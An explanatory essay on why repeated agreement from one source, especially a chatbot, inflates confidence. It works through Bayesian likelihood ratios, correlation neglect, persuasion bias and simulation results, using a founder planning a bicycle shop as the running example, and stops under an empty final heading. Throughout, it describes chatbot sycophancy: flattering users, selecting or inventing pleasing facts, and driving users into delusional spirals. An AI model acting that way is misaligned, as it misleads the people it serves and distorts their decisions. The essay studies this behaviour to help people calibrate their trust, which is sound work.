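# How repeated agreement from one source inflates confidence, and what restores calibrated updating

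## Why ten agreements can be worth less than they seem

If another person thinks a claim is true, that is some reason to believe it, and further agreement is usually further reason. But when all the agreement comes from one source, confidence tends to rise faster than the evidence warrants. Economists, psychologists and philosophers have studied versions of this error for decades, mostly in work on testimony and how opinions spread through groups. Chatbots built on large language models have made it an everyday problem, because they will discuss one idea for hours and tend to agree with the user.

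Suppose a woman tells a chatbot one evening about her plan to open a shop that repairs and resells electric bicycles. She asks about the name, the pricing, the neighbourhood and what a bank might think, and mentions how excited she is. By bedtime she has ten replies, all warm and approving, and she is much more confident in the plan. Whether she should be depends on where the ten replies came from.

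### Odds, likelihood ratios and calibration

Suppose her claim is that the shop, once open, will still be trading five years later. Her confidence in that claim before the conversation is her *prior*, and her confidence afterward is her *posterior*. Axios (2025), using federal data, gives a five-year survival rate of 51.6% for US businesses that opened in the year to March 2019. That figure covers only businesses that opened, so it is probably too high for a plan that nobody has yet costed. The chance would also be lower over a longer period, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *34.7 percent of business establishments born in 2013 were still operating* (2024) puts it at about one in three over ten years. A prior of 50% is reasonable for the five-year claim.

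*Odds* are the chance that a claim is true divided by the chance that it is false, so 50% is 1 to 1 and 80% is 4 to 1. They make it easy to apply Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability given new evidence. A report multiplies the odds by its *likelihood ratio*, which is the probability of the report if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false.

Suppose a seasoned investor approves 80% of the plans that will survive and 40% of the plans that will fail. The investor's approval has a likelihood ratio of 2, so it moves a founder from even odds that her plan will survive to odds of 2 to 1, or from 50% to 67%. If a chatbot approves 95% of the survivors and 90% of the failures, its approval has a ratio of about 1.06 and moves her from 50% to only 51%. However warmly it is worded, the chatbot's approval is weaker evidence because the chatbot approves bad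 plans almost as often as good ones.

If each of the ten approvals doubled the odds, together they would bring her to about 1,000 to 1. Multiplying this way assumes *conditional independence*, meaning that once we fix whether the claim is true, one report gives no information about the next. Under that assumption, an investor who had already approved a doomed plan nine times would still have only a 40% chance of approving it the tenth time. In reality, an investor who has liked a plan nine times will almost certainly like it again, whether the plan is good or bad, so the tenth approval has a likelihood ratio close to 1.

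A person is *calibrated* if about 80% of the claims she holds at 80% confidence are true, and likewise at other levels. If a hundred founders each ended such an evening 99% sure that their shop would last five years, and 52 of the shops did, the group would be badly miscalibrated, although the 52 founders whose shops lasted would feel vindicated. *Generative AI Use in Entrepreneurship* (2026), a review of research on founders who use these tools, cites work by Steyvers and colleagues suggesting that people's confidence in AI answers may be a poor guide to how accurate the answers are.

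### Repetition

The tenth approval may repeat evidence the founder already has, which is one reason to discount it. In section 265 of *Philosophical Investigations*, Ludwig Wittgenstein describes someone who is unsure whether he has remembered a train's departure time and checks by picturing the timetable page. Wittgenstein denies that this is a check, because the remembered page needs testing as much as the remembered time. He compares it to buying "several copies of the morning paper" to make sure that its contents are true. He was writing about private memory, but his principle that "justification consists in appealing to something independent" also applies to testimony. The second copy will carry the same story whether the story is true or false, so its likelihood ratio is 1.

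The second copy does rule out a misprint in the first. Pilditch, Hahn and Lagnado (2025), in *The problem of dependency*, work through a case where such a check has some value. A person who thinks there is a 50% chance of a thunderstorm tomorrow hears from a friend, Alex, that one is coming, and should raise the estimate to 68%. A second friend, Jessie, then says the same. If the two friends relied on separate weather reports, each right 80% of the time, the estimate should rise to 82%. If they relied on the same report, it should rise only to 76%. Jessie's word still adds something because it makes it less likely that Alex garbled the forecast. But it is evidence only of what the forecast said, so however many more friends repeated that forecast, the estimate could never exceed 80%, the forecast's own accuracy.

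The ten replies about the bicycle shop overlap more than that. Pilditch and colleagues distinguish sources that share evidence, sources that share a background and sources that confer with one another, and a chat combines all three. Every reply relies on the same description of the shop, written by the founder. The same model, with the same training, wrote all ten, and it could see the earlier replies when it wrote each new one. *Correlation neglect* means treating reports that share an origin as if they were independent, and so counting the shared part more than once.

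Dependence does not always weaken evidence. Pilditch and colleagues, drawing on Bovens and Hartmann, explain that repeated matching readings from a measuring device of unknown reliability can be stronger evidence than a reading from a second device, because they suggest that the first is not just generating noise. This argument is sound for thermometers but gives the founder little reassurance, since a chatbot that pleased everybody would be as consistent as one with excellent judgment.

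A later reply can still be informative. Suppose she learns from the seventh that the city requires a permit for storing lithium batteries, and she looks it up and finds that the permit is cheap. She has learned something about the shop, but the evidence is the permit, and it would be worth as much if someone who hated the idea had told her about it.

### Bias towards agreeing

Repetition makes a source's later approvals weaker evidence but doesn't affect the first, whereas a bias towards agreement weakens the first too. *Sycophancy* is a chatbot's tendency to agree with or validate the user whatever the merits. In the best-known episode, in 2025, OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update that had made the model "overly flattering or agreeable", according to its *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. OpenAI blamed an excessive focus on short-term feedback from users. LaMontagne's *AI Sycophancy* reports that when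 a user asked about a risky business idea, the model found a way to tell him that he was right, and Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* records praise for a venture selling literal "shit on a stick".

After the withdrawal, Futurism reported that ChatGPT objected when a user proposed a business matching people's jars with other people's spare lids. This single anecdote from Reddit doesn't show how often the model objected, but it illustrates why approval is worth more from a source that would reject the jar business than from one that would praise it.

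Approval from a source that nearly always approves cannot be strong evidence. Cheng and colleagues (2026), in a study in *Science* covered by The Decoder, compared how often eleven models and human respondents validated what people had done, in cases such as hanging trash on a tree in a park. Humans did so 39% of the time, and the most agreeable model did so 55 percentage points more often, or about 94% of the time. If that model approved business plans at the same rate, and half the plans were going to fail, it would have to approve at least 88% of the failures, even if it approved every plan that was going to survive. Its approval would then have a likelihood ratio of at most 1.14, enough to raise a founder's estimate of success from 50% to 53%. For the least agreeable model, which validated people 77% of the time, the same calculation allows a ratio of up to 1.85, which would make its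 approval useful evidence. A high approval rate therefore sets only an upper limit on how informative approval can be, and models may approve business plans at a different rate than they approve people's conduct.

There is also evidence that chatbots can tell good plans from bad ones. *Generative AI Use in Entrepreneurship* describes a 2024 study by Csaszar and colleagues in which AI evaluations of startup plans correlated with those of experienced investors, and a 2026 study by Kleinert and Urbig in which AI evaluations distinguished ventures that later raised money from those that did not. Ventures that raise money can still fail, and a chatbot's evaluation of a plan may differ from its reply to a founder who has just told it she is excited. Still, given these results, it would be unreasonable for the founder to disregard all ten replies.

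Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, define the *sycophancy rate*, π, as the probability that on a given turn the chatbot picks its reply to please the user instead of reporting an honest judgment. At π = 0.6, about six of the ten replies to the founder would be chosen to please, and nothing on the screen would show which six. Chandra and colleagues suggest 50% to 70% as a rough figure for leading models, citing 2025 measurements by Fanous and colleagues. That range looks high as an estimate of π. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, give the measured rate of sycophantic behaviour as 58.2% of cases, but the models replaced a correct answer with an incorrect one in only 14.7%. *BASIL* (2025), a paper on measuring sycophancy, points out that a user's objection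 may contain real evidence, in which case a model that changes its answer may be updating properly.

Chandra and colleagues also consider a chatbot that reports only true facts but picks the ones that please the user. It might tell the founder that sales of electric bicycles are growing and leave out that two nearby repair shops closed last year. *Selection neglect* is treating evidence chosen to point one way as if it were a fair sample. If she does this, she could check every fact in the conversation, find no error, and still come away too confident.

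### Feedback from the user's own opinion

A chatbot that praised every business plan would be biased whatever the founder's mood, but chatbots also respond to the opinion the user has expressed. Batista and Griffiths invite readers to ask a chatbot whether movies are getting longer, "or is it just me?", and then to ask whether they are getting shorter. The answer is likely to be yes both times. If the founder had first said that the bicycle shop was probably a foolish idea, she might have received ten replies praising her caution.

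Batista and Griffiths model this as a sampling problem. A sycophantic source draws its examples from the user's hypothesis, rather than from the world as an impartial source would, so she sees the kind of evidence she would expect if she were right. She treats each example as evidence about the world and grows more confident, even though her own guess alone determined what she saw. The process can also reinforce itself, because an approving reply raises her confidence, she writes her next message with more conviction, and that message prompts the next reply. Chandra and colleagues propose this loop as the mechanism behind delusional spirals, in which chatbot users become dangerously confident in outlandish beliefs.

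Repetition, bias and feedback often occur together, but each can occur alone. An honest investor who reads the same page ten times is repetitive but unbiased. An uncle who praises every plan he hears is biased even if he hears this one only once. A consultant who recommends whichever option the client seems to prefer is responding to feedback, but he may have no general fondness for new ventures and would be pessimistic with a pessimistic client. Fixing one of these problems can therefore leave another in place. If the founder presented the plan as a stranger's and kept her feelings out of it, she would weaken the feedback, but a chatbot that approved of nearly everything would still approve of her plan. And if she found an entirely impartial source, she would learn little more from asking it ten times about the same description than from asking once.

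### The right rule with the wrong picture

*Rational updating* means applying Bayes' rule with a correct model of how the reports came about. *Boundedly rational updating* uses a simplified rule or a wrong model of the source. *Persuasion bias, social influence, and uni-dimensional opinions* (DeMarzo, Vayanos and Zwiebel, 2003) presents an influential theory based on one such shortcut, in which people fail to account for possible repetition and so treat old information as new. Memory can produce the same result even without a wrong model of the source. In the model of social media feeds in *Influence of Repetition through Limited Recall* (Sassine, Rahimian and Eckles, 2022), messages accumulate and interfere with one another until the reader can no longer recall particular ones, which leads to double-counting. Late in the evening, the founder may remember many encouraging points but not that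 several of them were the same.

She can also go wrong while remembering everything and calculating correctly. Suppose she assumes the chatbot is about as informative as the seasoned investor, with a likelihood ratio of 2, when its true ratio is 1.06. After the first approval, she applies Bayes' rule correctly and concludes that the shop has a 67% chance, when the warranted figure is 51%. The error is entirely in her estimate of how informative the chatbot is, so checking the calculation wouldn't reveal it. Pilditch and colleagues make the general point that Bayesian methods provide a formalism, and the answers are only as good as the model of the situation someone builds with it.

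Chandra and colleagues call a person in this position a *naive user*: she updates by Bayes' rule but wrongly assumes that the source is impartial, which amounts to setting π at zero. An *informed user*, by contrast, allows for sycophancy and estimates its rate while learning about the claim. They describe even the naive user as rational, since her inferences are perfect given her assumption. Under the stricter definition, which requires a correct model of the source, she is boundedly rational. Under either definition, telling her to reason more carefully will not help, because she needs to learn something about the chatbot.

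The founder, or anyone advising her, first has to work out how confident she should be. This requires estimating how often this source would have approved of a bad plan, and how much each reply depends on the previous ones and on her own enthusiasm. She then has to detect the error, which she can't do from a single outcome, since the shop's survival would not show that 99% was the right figure. Next, she has to choose a remedy that fits the cause, because one that corrects for feedback may not correct for repetition. Finally, she has to check that the remedy worked, which a fall in confidence alone does not show. If the plan deserved 67% confidence and a warning about flattering chatbots scared her into lowering hers to 50%, she would now be underconfident.

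## Calculating what one agreement and many agreements are worth

### One agreement

The simplest case is the first approval the founder receives. Suppose the chatbot has an honest judgment about whether her shop will last five years, and this judgment is right with probability q whether or not the shop lasts. With probability π, the sycophancy rate, the chatbot says yes regardless of that judgment.

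If the shop will last, she can hear a yes in two ways. The chatbot may be flattering her, with probability π, or it may be reporting a correct judgment, with probability (1 − π)q. If the shop will fail, the flattery is just as likely, and an honest yes requires a mistaken judgment, with probability (1 − π)(1 − q). Dividing the first total by the second gives the likelihood ratio of a yes:

[π + (1 − π)q] / [π + (1 − π)(1 − q)]

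Suppose a user is 50% confident in a claim and asks a chatbot whose honest answers are right 80% of the time (q = 0.8). The likelihood ratio is the chance that it says yes if the claim is true, divided by the chance that it says yes if the claim is false. If the chatbot never flatters, the ratio is 0.8/0.2, or 4, and one yes should raise her confidence to 80%. If it flatters half the time, saying yes whether or not the claim is true, the ratio is 0.9/0.6, or 1.5, and her confidence should rise only to 60%. If it always flatters, the ratio is 1 and her confidence should stay at 50%.

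A chatbot never objects when it is flattering her, so an objection has probability (1 − π)(1 − q) if the shop will last and (1 − π)q if it will fail. The factor (1 − π) cancels, so the ratio of the two is (1 − q)/q, or 1 to 4, for any π below 1. An objection from a chatbot that flatters half the time should therefore lower her confidence that the shop will last from 50% to 20%, just as an objection from one that never flatters would. Flattery does make objections rarer, since she would now hear one for about 40% of doomed plans instead of 80%.

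This asymmetry depends on yes being the answer that pleases her. If she had begun by calling the shop a foolish idea, or had asked for a harsh critique, no might be the pleasing answer, and a yes would then have the full ratio of 4. A routine caution at the end of an enthusiastic reply doesn't count as a no if the chatbot adds one to every plan.

Improving the chatbot's judgment makes a yes only a little more informative. Even if its judgment were never wrong, the ratio would be only 1/π, because it would still flatter the owners of failing shops with probability π. At π = 0.5, perfect judgment would bring her confidence to 67%, while ending the flattery and leaving judgment at 80% accuracy would bring it to 80%. The disagreement over how to measure π therefore matters. With 80% accuracy, one yes would justify 58% confidence at a π of 0.58, close to the broader of the two figures that Batista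 and Griffiths cite, and 72% at a π of 0.15, close to the narrower figure.

### Ten agreements

Now suppose she hears ten yeses in a row, with q at 0.8 and π at 0.5. How much they should change her confidence depends on how independently the chatbot generates each answer.

The source may either flatter her or report its judgment on the first turn, then repeat that answer nine times. The ten yeses would then count as only one piece of evidence, and she should be 60% confident.

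Alternatively, the chatbot's judgment may stay fixed while its flattery varies, as if it tossed a coin on every turn to decide whether to flatter. If its honest judgment is yes, she will hear yes every time. If its honest judgment is no, she will hear ten yeses only if the coin lands on flattery all ten times, which has a chance of 1 in 1,024. Ten yeses then have a probability of 0.8 + 0.2/1,024 if the shop will last and 0.2 + 0.8/1,024 if it will fail. The ratio is just under 4, so her confidence that the shop will last should be about 80%. By then she can be nearly certain what the chatbot's honest judgment is. Asking more can't raise her confidence in the shop above 80%, because that judgment is wrong one time in five.

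Finally, the chatbot might form a new, independent judgment each time. She can multiply the ratios only in this case. Ten factors of 1.5 multiply to about 58, which raises her confidence to 98.3%.

| What she hears | One verdict repeated | Fixed judgment, fresh flattery | Independent verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 yes | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| 2 yeses | 60% | 68% | 69% |
| 5 yeses | 60% | 78% | 88% |
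| 10 yeses | 60% | 80% | 98.3% |
| 9 yeses and 1 no | cannot happen | 20% | 91% |

After two yeses the last two columns barely differ, so wrongly assuming that the replies are independent causes only a small error at first, but the error grows with every turn. The gap is largest in the bottom row, where the chatbot says yes nine times and no once. If the chatbot's judgment is fixed, the single no shows that it is unfavourable, and all nine yeses must have been flattery. A founder who simply counts nine favourable replies out of ten would be 91% confident when she should be 20% confident.

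An ordinary chat is closest to the first column, because the earlier replies and the founder's excitement are still in the conversation when the chatbot writes its tenth reply. If she pasted the same description into ten separate chats, she would move towards the second column, because the replies could vary more by chance. She would not reach the third, because every reply would still come from the same model and be based on the same description.

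Asking again can bring new evidence if there is something new to judge. If she adds a quote for the lease and three months of takings from a market stall, an honest chatbot could change its answer, because those facts are likely to differ between a shop that will last and one that will fail. She still has to allow for flattery. The calculations so far assume that she knows how common flattery is, but a long run of yeses is itself a reason to suspect that it is very common.

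### When a second opinion counts

Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asks how a layperson should choose between two experts who disagree, and whether counting the other experts on each side helps. He imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. The agreement of a thousand followers seems to add nothing to the guru's own opinion, even though each is exactly as reliable as he is.

Goldman supports this with a short derivation in which X and Y both believe a claim. The likelihood ratio of the two beliefs together is X's own ratio multiplied by a second fraction, which is the probability that Y agrees with X when the claim is true divided by the probability that Y agrees with X when it is false. If Y follows X blindly, both probabilities are 1, so the fraction is 1 and Y adds nothing. The fraction is also 1 if Y agrees with X only 80% or 40% of the time, provided Y is just as likely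 to agree when X is wrong as when X is right. Goldman calls such a person a "non-discriminating reflector".

By the end of the evening, another yes from the chatbot with a fixed judgment adds almost no evidence about whether the shop will last. After nine yeses, the probability of a tenth is 99.98% if the shop will last and 99.6% if it will fail, so the tenth has a likelihood ratio of 1.004.

Y's agreement adds something only if Y is more likely to agree with X when X is right than when X is wrong. Goldman describes two ways this can happen. Y may reach the belief by a separate route, as a second eyewitness does, or a laboratory that runs its own experiment. Or Y may start from X's reasons but examine them critically, raising objections that X never considered and finding that they fail. The founder's accountant could do the first by rebuilding the forecast from suppliers' invoices, or the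 second by looking for flaws in the chatbot's argument, and either way she might end up disagreeing with the chatbot.

Goldman argued that independence is a poor default assumption about experts because people who work in one field very often share influences. He was replying to the philosopher John Pollock, who had suggested that we may treat experts' opinions as independent until we have reason not to, which would justify judging a view by how many experts hold it. Independence is a much worse default for ten replies from one model.

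Other philosophers have doubted that dependence is what makes such opinions worthless. Barnett's *Belief Dependence* sets out Jennifer Lackey's 2013 argument using the case of a student who cheats in a logic exam by looking at three classmates' papers. Anna has one answer, and Beth and Chad have the other, but Chad copied Beth. Lackey argues that the value of Chad's agreement depends on how he copied. If he checked Beth's working, or satisfied himself that she was good at logic, his agreement is some evidence for her answer. If he copied mindlessly, we can dismiss his opinion because he was irrational, without needing a special rule about dependence.

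Barnett answers with a case in which everyone is rational and nobody copies. In it, millions of people judge a chicken's sex by its strut, a method that is right 90% of the time and that no one ever misapplies. If they all judge the same bird to be male, we should be 90% confident that it is, just as we would be if only one of them had looked. In Barnett's view, the extra opinions are worthless because anyone who knew the first could have predicted the rest with certainty.

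This account also explains what is right in Lackey's argument. Suppose Beth is right five times in six, so her answer alone justifies 83% confidence. If Chad always copies her, his agreement leaves confidence at 83%. If he works independently and is equally reliable, his agreement raises it to 96%. Barnett also considers a case where Chad copies Beth but has a 50% chance of catching any mistake she makes. His agreement is then twice as likely when she is right as when she is wrong, which raises confidence to 91%.

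The chickens are a better comparison for a language model than the guru is. Replies in ten separate chats don't copy one another, but they come from one method applied to one description. Variation among the replies doesn't necessarily make them independent, as another of Barnett's examples shows. Chad rolls a die and copies Beth's answer unless he rolls a six, in which case he writes down the opposite. Nobody can predict his answer with certainty, and he is right more often than not, but someone who already knows Beth's answer learns from his only whether he rolled a six. Random variation in a chatbot's replies can likewise make them less predictable without adding information about the shop.

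Coady, in *When experts disagree*, also denies that Goldman's principle is true in general, and objects to an assumption in Goldman's formal argument. The calculation still holds when further agreement is equally likely whether the claim is true or false. It is less clear how often human followers meet this condition, because people usually exercise some judgment in choosing whom to follow, a choice that isn't involved when a model answers the same question twice.

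### How many estimates she really has

Suppose the founder also asks ten times for an estimate of first-year sales, and the errors have a standard deviation (roughly the size of a typical miss) of $40,000. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel, and the average of the ten estimates has a typical miss of only about $12,600. If they are correlated, all ten estimates share part of the error, and averaging can't remove that part.

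When every pair of errors has the same correlation ρ, and each error has variance σ², the average of n estimates has a variance of σ²[1 + (n − 1)ρ]/n. An average of independent estimates would have a variance of σ² divided by their number. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent estimates that would be just as precise:

effective number = n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

Ten estimates with a correlation of 0.5 count as 10/5.5, or about 1.8, independent estimates, and their average has a typical miss of about $29,700. As n grows, the effective number approaches 1/ρ, so at this correlation no number of estimates can count as more than two. At a correlation of 0.9, ten count as 1.1. Clemen and Winkler (1985) studied the general problem in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, especially for normally distributed errors, and described the upper limits on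 precision as "remarkably low".

When the errors in estimates are negatively correlated, the estimates count for more than their number. The average of two estimates whose errors have a correlation of −0.5 is as precise as the average of four independent ones, because when one is too high the other tends to be too low. Something similar holds for verdicts. In Barnett's example, Beth and Chad have such different strengths that they almost never get the same question wrong. If they never did, their agreement would guarantee the right answer. A founder who can afford only two advisers may therefore do better with a bicycle mechanic and an accountant than with two accountants, if each knows enough to judge the plan.

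The effective number measures precision but doesn't account for constant bias. If flattery adds $30,000 to every estimate, the average of a million estimates will still be $30,000 too high, and the correlation between their errors will not reveal the bias.

### People who treat every report as new

This is what the founder ought to conclude. Economists have also worked out what happens to people who skip these corrections, and DeMarzo and colleagues did so for a group whose members keep talking to one another. They call the shortcut of treating old information as new *persuasion bias*.

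In this example, a founder expects first-year sales of $240,000. Her sister and a friend have looked into the question separately, and each expects $135,000. All three have equally good information, so the best estimate is the plain average, $170,000. The founder talks to her sister and the friend, who never talk to each other.

In the first round, everyone reasons correctly. The founder averages three independent opinions and gets $170,000. Her sister has heard only the founder, so she averages two opinions and gets $187,500, and the friend does the same.

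The mistake comes in the second round, when the founder hears $187,500 from both the sister and the friend. She should stay at $170,000, because each of their figures is half her own original opinion and half an opinion she has already counted. Instead she treats them as two new estimates, averages again and moves up to about $181,700. In the same round, the sister and the friend hear $170,000 from the founder. They could have recognised it as the pooled view of all three and adopted it, but they average it with their own figure and get $178,750. If all three keep averaging this way, they settle on $180,000.

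The founder's first guess ended up with three sevenths of the weight instead of one third. She knew no more than the others, but they both listened to her, and she then heard her own optimism repeated in their opinions. DeMarzo and colleagues call this *social influence*: a person's weight in the group's final opinion depends on her connections as well as her accuracy. All three also think they have reason to grow more certain with every round, because each round looks like fresh support.

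In the model, some differences of opinion also fade more slowly than others under repeated averaging, and the network alone determines which ones last longest. In the example, the slowest to fade is the difference between the sister and the friend, who never speak, with the founder halfway between them. The same difference would fade slowest if they were discussing rents or bank loans. DeMarzo and colleagues show that, in general, opinions on many separate issues come to line up along a single spectrum, like left and right in politics. *Influential listeners* (Corazzini, Pavesi and colleagues, 2012) tested the theory in an experiment and found that a person's influence also depended on how many others they listened to. The paper therefore proposes a broader rule that includes persuasion bias as an extreme case.

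### What a persuader can do with copies

The founder and her sister mislead each other by accident. In *Persuasion with Correlation Neglect*, Levy, Moreno de Barreda and Razin (2022) ask how far someone could mislead people like them on purpose. In their model, a sender designs a set of reports for a receiver who knows exactly how reliable each one is. Her only mistake is to treat the reports as independent.

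Their simplest case also applies to the founder. Suppose the claim is now that the shop will last ten years. She starts at one in three and will sign a long lease if her confidence reaches 50%. A promoter wants her to sign whether or not the shop will last. If he can show her only one report, his best option is to commission one that approves every shop that will last and half of those that will fail. An approval then doubles her odds, which raises her confidence to exactly 50%, so she signs in half of the cases where the shop will fail.

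Now suppose the promoter shows her ten reports that are secretly copies of one another. Each can be much less discriminating than before, favorable for every good shop and 93% of the bad ones. She knows that one favorable report should multiply her odds that the shop is good by only about 1.07. But she treats the ten as independent, so she doubles her odds and signs, when her confidence should have been 35%. The promoter now succeeds with 93% of the bad shops, and with more copies he can get as close to 100% as he likes. Knowing how weak each report was did not protect her, because she didn't know that all ten were copies of one report.

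It is harder to make someone believe the opposite of the truth, whichever way the truth lies. Copies alone can't do this more than half the time, since a favourable report must appear more often when the shop will last than when it will fail. Levy and colleagues show that a sender can do better by mixing reports that contradict one another. Suppose a founder starts at even odds and receives ten reports, each right 60% of the time. When the shop will last, the sender makes all ten favourable one third of the time and only four favourable the other two thirds. Each report is still right 60% of the time, as the founder believes. But she treats the reports as independent, so when she sees four favourable and six unfavourable, she concludes that the shop has about a 31% chance of lasting. The sender does the reverse when the shop will fail, and so misleads her two thirds of the time, compared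 with 40% for a single report.

A reader who knew of the arrangement could be certain that the shop would last, because exactly four favourable reports appear only when it will. The founder has all the information she needs but draws the wrong conclusion from it. Levy and colleagues prove that, with enough reports, a sender can bring such a receiver arbitrarily close to any belief he chooses, with probability approaching 1.

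They describe this as a worst case, in which the sender can plan every report in advance and commit to the plan, and the receiver suspects nothing. A chatbot that agrees too readily has no such plan, and a real founder would probably suspect some overlap. But the promoter's method requires only a weakly favourable report, repeated to someone who counts each repetition, and this can happen unplanned during an evening of chatting with an agreeable chatbot.

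### When the AI knows what she already knows

Double counting can do harm even if the AI is honest. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, model a person who combines her own information with an AI's. The person and the AI draw small, independent clues about some quantity from a common pool, and each estimates the quantity from the clues they have. The *overlap coefficient*, λ, is the share of the AI's clues that the person already had.

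If she allows for the overlap, access to the AI never makes her estimate worse on average. Amin and colleagues also consider a person with correlation neglect, who knows how precise each estimate is but treats the two as independent. For her, the benefit of the AI is the value of its new clues minus a penalty for misusing the old ones, which can be negative overall.

Suppose she has ten equally good clues about first-year sales and no useful prior estimate. The AI has two clues, both among her ten. On her own, she would have an average squared error of 1/10, in units where a single clue has an error of 1. When she combines the two estimates, the shared clues and their errors count twice, and her average squared error rises to 1/9. She believes she now has twelve clues and an error of 1/12, so she is more confident but less accurate. More generally, an AI with far fewer clues than she has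 will make her estimate worse if she already had more than half of its clues.

The effect of improving the AI depends on the overlap, λ. When λ is low, even a person who neglects correlation benefits from a weak AI. When λ is intermediate, a weak AI harms her and a stronger one helps. When λ is high, Amin and colleagues find that the person assisted by AI is never the best option. The person alone does best until the AI improves enough to do better alone. If she never learns to use the AI better, the AI alone eventually becomes the best option at every level of overlap.

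A better model doesn't necessarily reduce overlap. Amin and colleagues show that if each generation of AI draws more clues at random from the same accessible pool, λ stays roughly constant, because the AI draws familiar and unfamiliar clues in fixed proportions. λ can change if the AI gains access to a new kind of information, or if people themselves look at different information.

Agreement can raise confidence sharply when the sources' evidence does not overlap. Amin and colleagues consider a disease that affects one person in a thousand, where a doctor and an AI each detect 70% of cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy people. One flag raises the chance of disease to only 6.5%, but two flags from independent evidence raise it to 83.1%. If the AI had simply reproduced the doctor's reading of the same scan, the chance would have stayed at 6.5% after the second flag.

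Almost all of the chatbot's information about the founder's shop came from her own messages, so λ is close to 1 on that subject and the chatbot's agreement adds very little. But she may have known nothing about fire rules for storing lithium batteries before she asked. If so, λ is close to 0 there, and she can weight the chatbot's information according to its accuracy.

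## Updating on a source that follows your opinion

In the calculations so far, the answer that pleased the user was always "yes", which left out the chatbot's tendency to follow the user's opinion. Two papers from February 2026 show how this tendency affects someone who updates by Bayes' rule, one with a short proof and the other with a simulation.

### Replies that echo a guess

In Batista and Griffiths's sampling model, a person divides her belief among several hypotheses and states one, choosing each with probability equal to her belief in it. A chatbot then gives her an example drawn from the hypothesis she stated, and she updates as if the example came from the world.

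Let p(h) be her belief in hypothesis h before the reply, g the guess she states, and p(d | g) the probability of reply d if g is true. Her belief in h after the reply, averaged over all the guesses she might state and all the replies she might get, is

Σ_g Σ_d p(g) p(d | g) × [p(d | h) p(h) / Σ_k p(d | k) p(k)]

The part in brackets is Bayes' rule, and the part before it is how often that guess and that reply occur together. The brackets don't contain g, because she updates without considering that her own guess produced the reply. We can therefore add up over the guesses first:

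Σ_d [p(d | h) p(h) / Σ_k p(d | k) p(k)] × Σ_g p(d | g) p(g)

The final sum is the same quantity as the denominator, written with a different letter, so the two cancel:

Σ_d p(d | h) p(h) = p(h)

The last step holds because the probabilities of all possible replies, given h, add up to 1. So, on average, the reply does not change her belief.

Suppose 100 founders are each 70% confident that their shops will last, and that an example is encouraging 60% of the time if a shop will last and 40% of the time if it will fail. Seventy founders tell the chatbot that their shops will last, and 42 of them get an encouraging example. The other 30 say that their shops will fail, and 12 of them get an encouraging example. Confidence rises to 78% among the 54 founders who got an encouraging example and falls to 61% among the other 46, so their average confidence is still 70%.

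An individual founder's confidence moves away from 70%. Over many replies, Bayes' rule favours whichever hypothesis best predicts them. That would be the hypothesis closest to the truth if the replies came from the world, but here they come from the founder's guess, so no hypothesis predicts them better than that guess. If she keeps saying that the shop will last, about six in ten examples will be encouraging. Ten typical replies raise her confidence from 70% to 84%, and a hundred raise it to 99.99%.

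By the end, about 70 founders are nearly certain their shops will last, and about 30 are nearly certain theirs will fail. Suppose the original 70% was calibrated, so that 70 of the 100 shops do last, and that each founder's choice of guess was unrelated to whether her shop lasted. Then 49 of the 70 optimists and 9 of the 30 pessimists are right, so all 100 founders are nearly certain but only 58 are correct. They knew just as much about their shops before the conversation, when their confidence was calibrated.

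The result still holds if each founder draws a new guess from her current belief before every reply. Each possible sequence of replies has the same probability as before, and she still ends up nearly certain of one hypothesis. But the claim that beliefs stay the same on average applies to people who voice their doubts in proportion to how strongly they feel them. If all 100 founders instead stated the hypothesis they favoured, as an excited person probably would, the average would rise from 70% to 71% after one reply and approach 100% if they kept saying it. Batista and Griffiths also tested the prediction about confidence in an experiment, but the proof requires only that a person be mistaken about where the examples come from.

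### A simulated conversation

Chandra and colleagues simulated a harsher version, in which the chatbot can pick the most pleasing reply rather than a typical one. Suppose the founder's shop is going to fail, and she starts out 50% confident that it will succeed. Each round has four steps.

1. She states an opinion, saying that the shop will last with a probability equal to her current confidence that it will.
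2. The chatbot privately sees two new facts. Each is discouraging with probability 3/5 and encouraging with probability 2/5. If the shop were going to last, these probabilities would be the other way round.
3. With probability 1 − π, the chatbot picks one of the two facts at random and reports it truthfully. With probability π, it gives whichever reply would most increase her confidence in the opinion she just stated.
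4. She updates by Bayes' rule.

Chandra and colleagues ran 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds each at every setting. They called a conversation a catastrophic spiral if the user ever became 99% confident in the falsehood, which here is that the shop will last.

The study compared two kinds of user and two kinds of chatbot. Naive users trusted every reply, while informed users allowed for the possibility of flattery. One chatbot could invent facts when it flattered, and the other could only choose between the two true facts it had seen.

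| | Chatbot may invent facts | Chatbot limited to true facts |
|---|---|---|
| Naive user | Spirals rise with π, reaching about half of conversations at π = 1 | Fewer spirals, but still above the honest baseline from π = 0.1 |
| Informed user | Far fewer spirals; above the baseline from π = 0.1 to 0.5, then declining from 0.6 | Fewer than for the naive user, but rising with π and above the baseline from 0.2 |

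The baseline is above zero because honest facts can mislead by chance. The naive user multiplies her odds that the shop will last by 1.5 after each encouraging reply and divides them by 1.5 after each discouraging one. To reach 99% from even odds, she needs twelve more encouraging replies than discouraging ones. With an honest chatbot and unlimited time, the chance that this ever happens is (2/3)¹², or about 0.8%, and slightly lower in 100 rounds.

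At π = 1, a chatbot that may invent facts ignores the real ones. It encourages the founder when she says the shop will last and discourages her when she says it will fail. The conversation would go the same way if the shop were going to succeed, so users are as likely to end up certain of the falsehood as of the truth. Very few stay in between, so the rate of false certainty reaches one half and goes no higher. Users rarely stay uncertain because once they lean one way, the next reply is more likely to push them further that way. At 50% confidence that the shop will last, the founder is as likely to be encouraged as discouraged, but at 70% she is encouraged 70% of the time. (In Batista and Griffiths' model, with the same probabilities, she would be encouraged 54% of the time.)

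In *The Sycophancy Externality*, Konigsberg (2026) re-ran the model with 50-round conversations. Of the naive users, 44.5% ended 99% confident in the falsehood at π = 0.8, and 50.6% did at π = 1. Doubling the conversation's length therefore matters little for a heavily sycophantic chatbot, because most users who reach that confidence do so in the first half.

### When every fact is true

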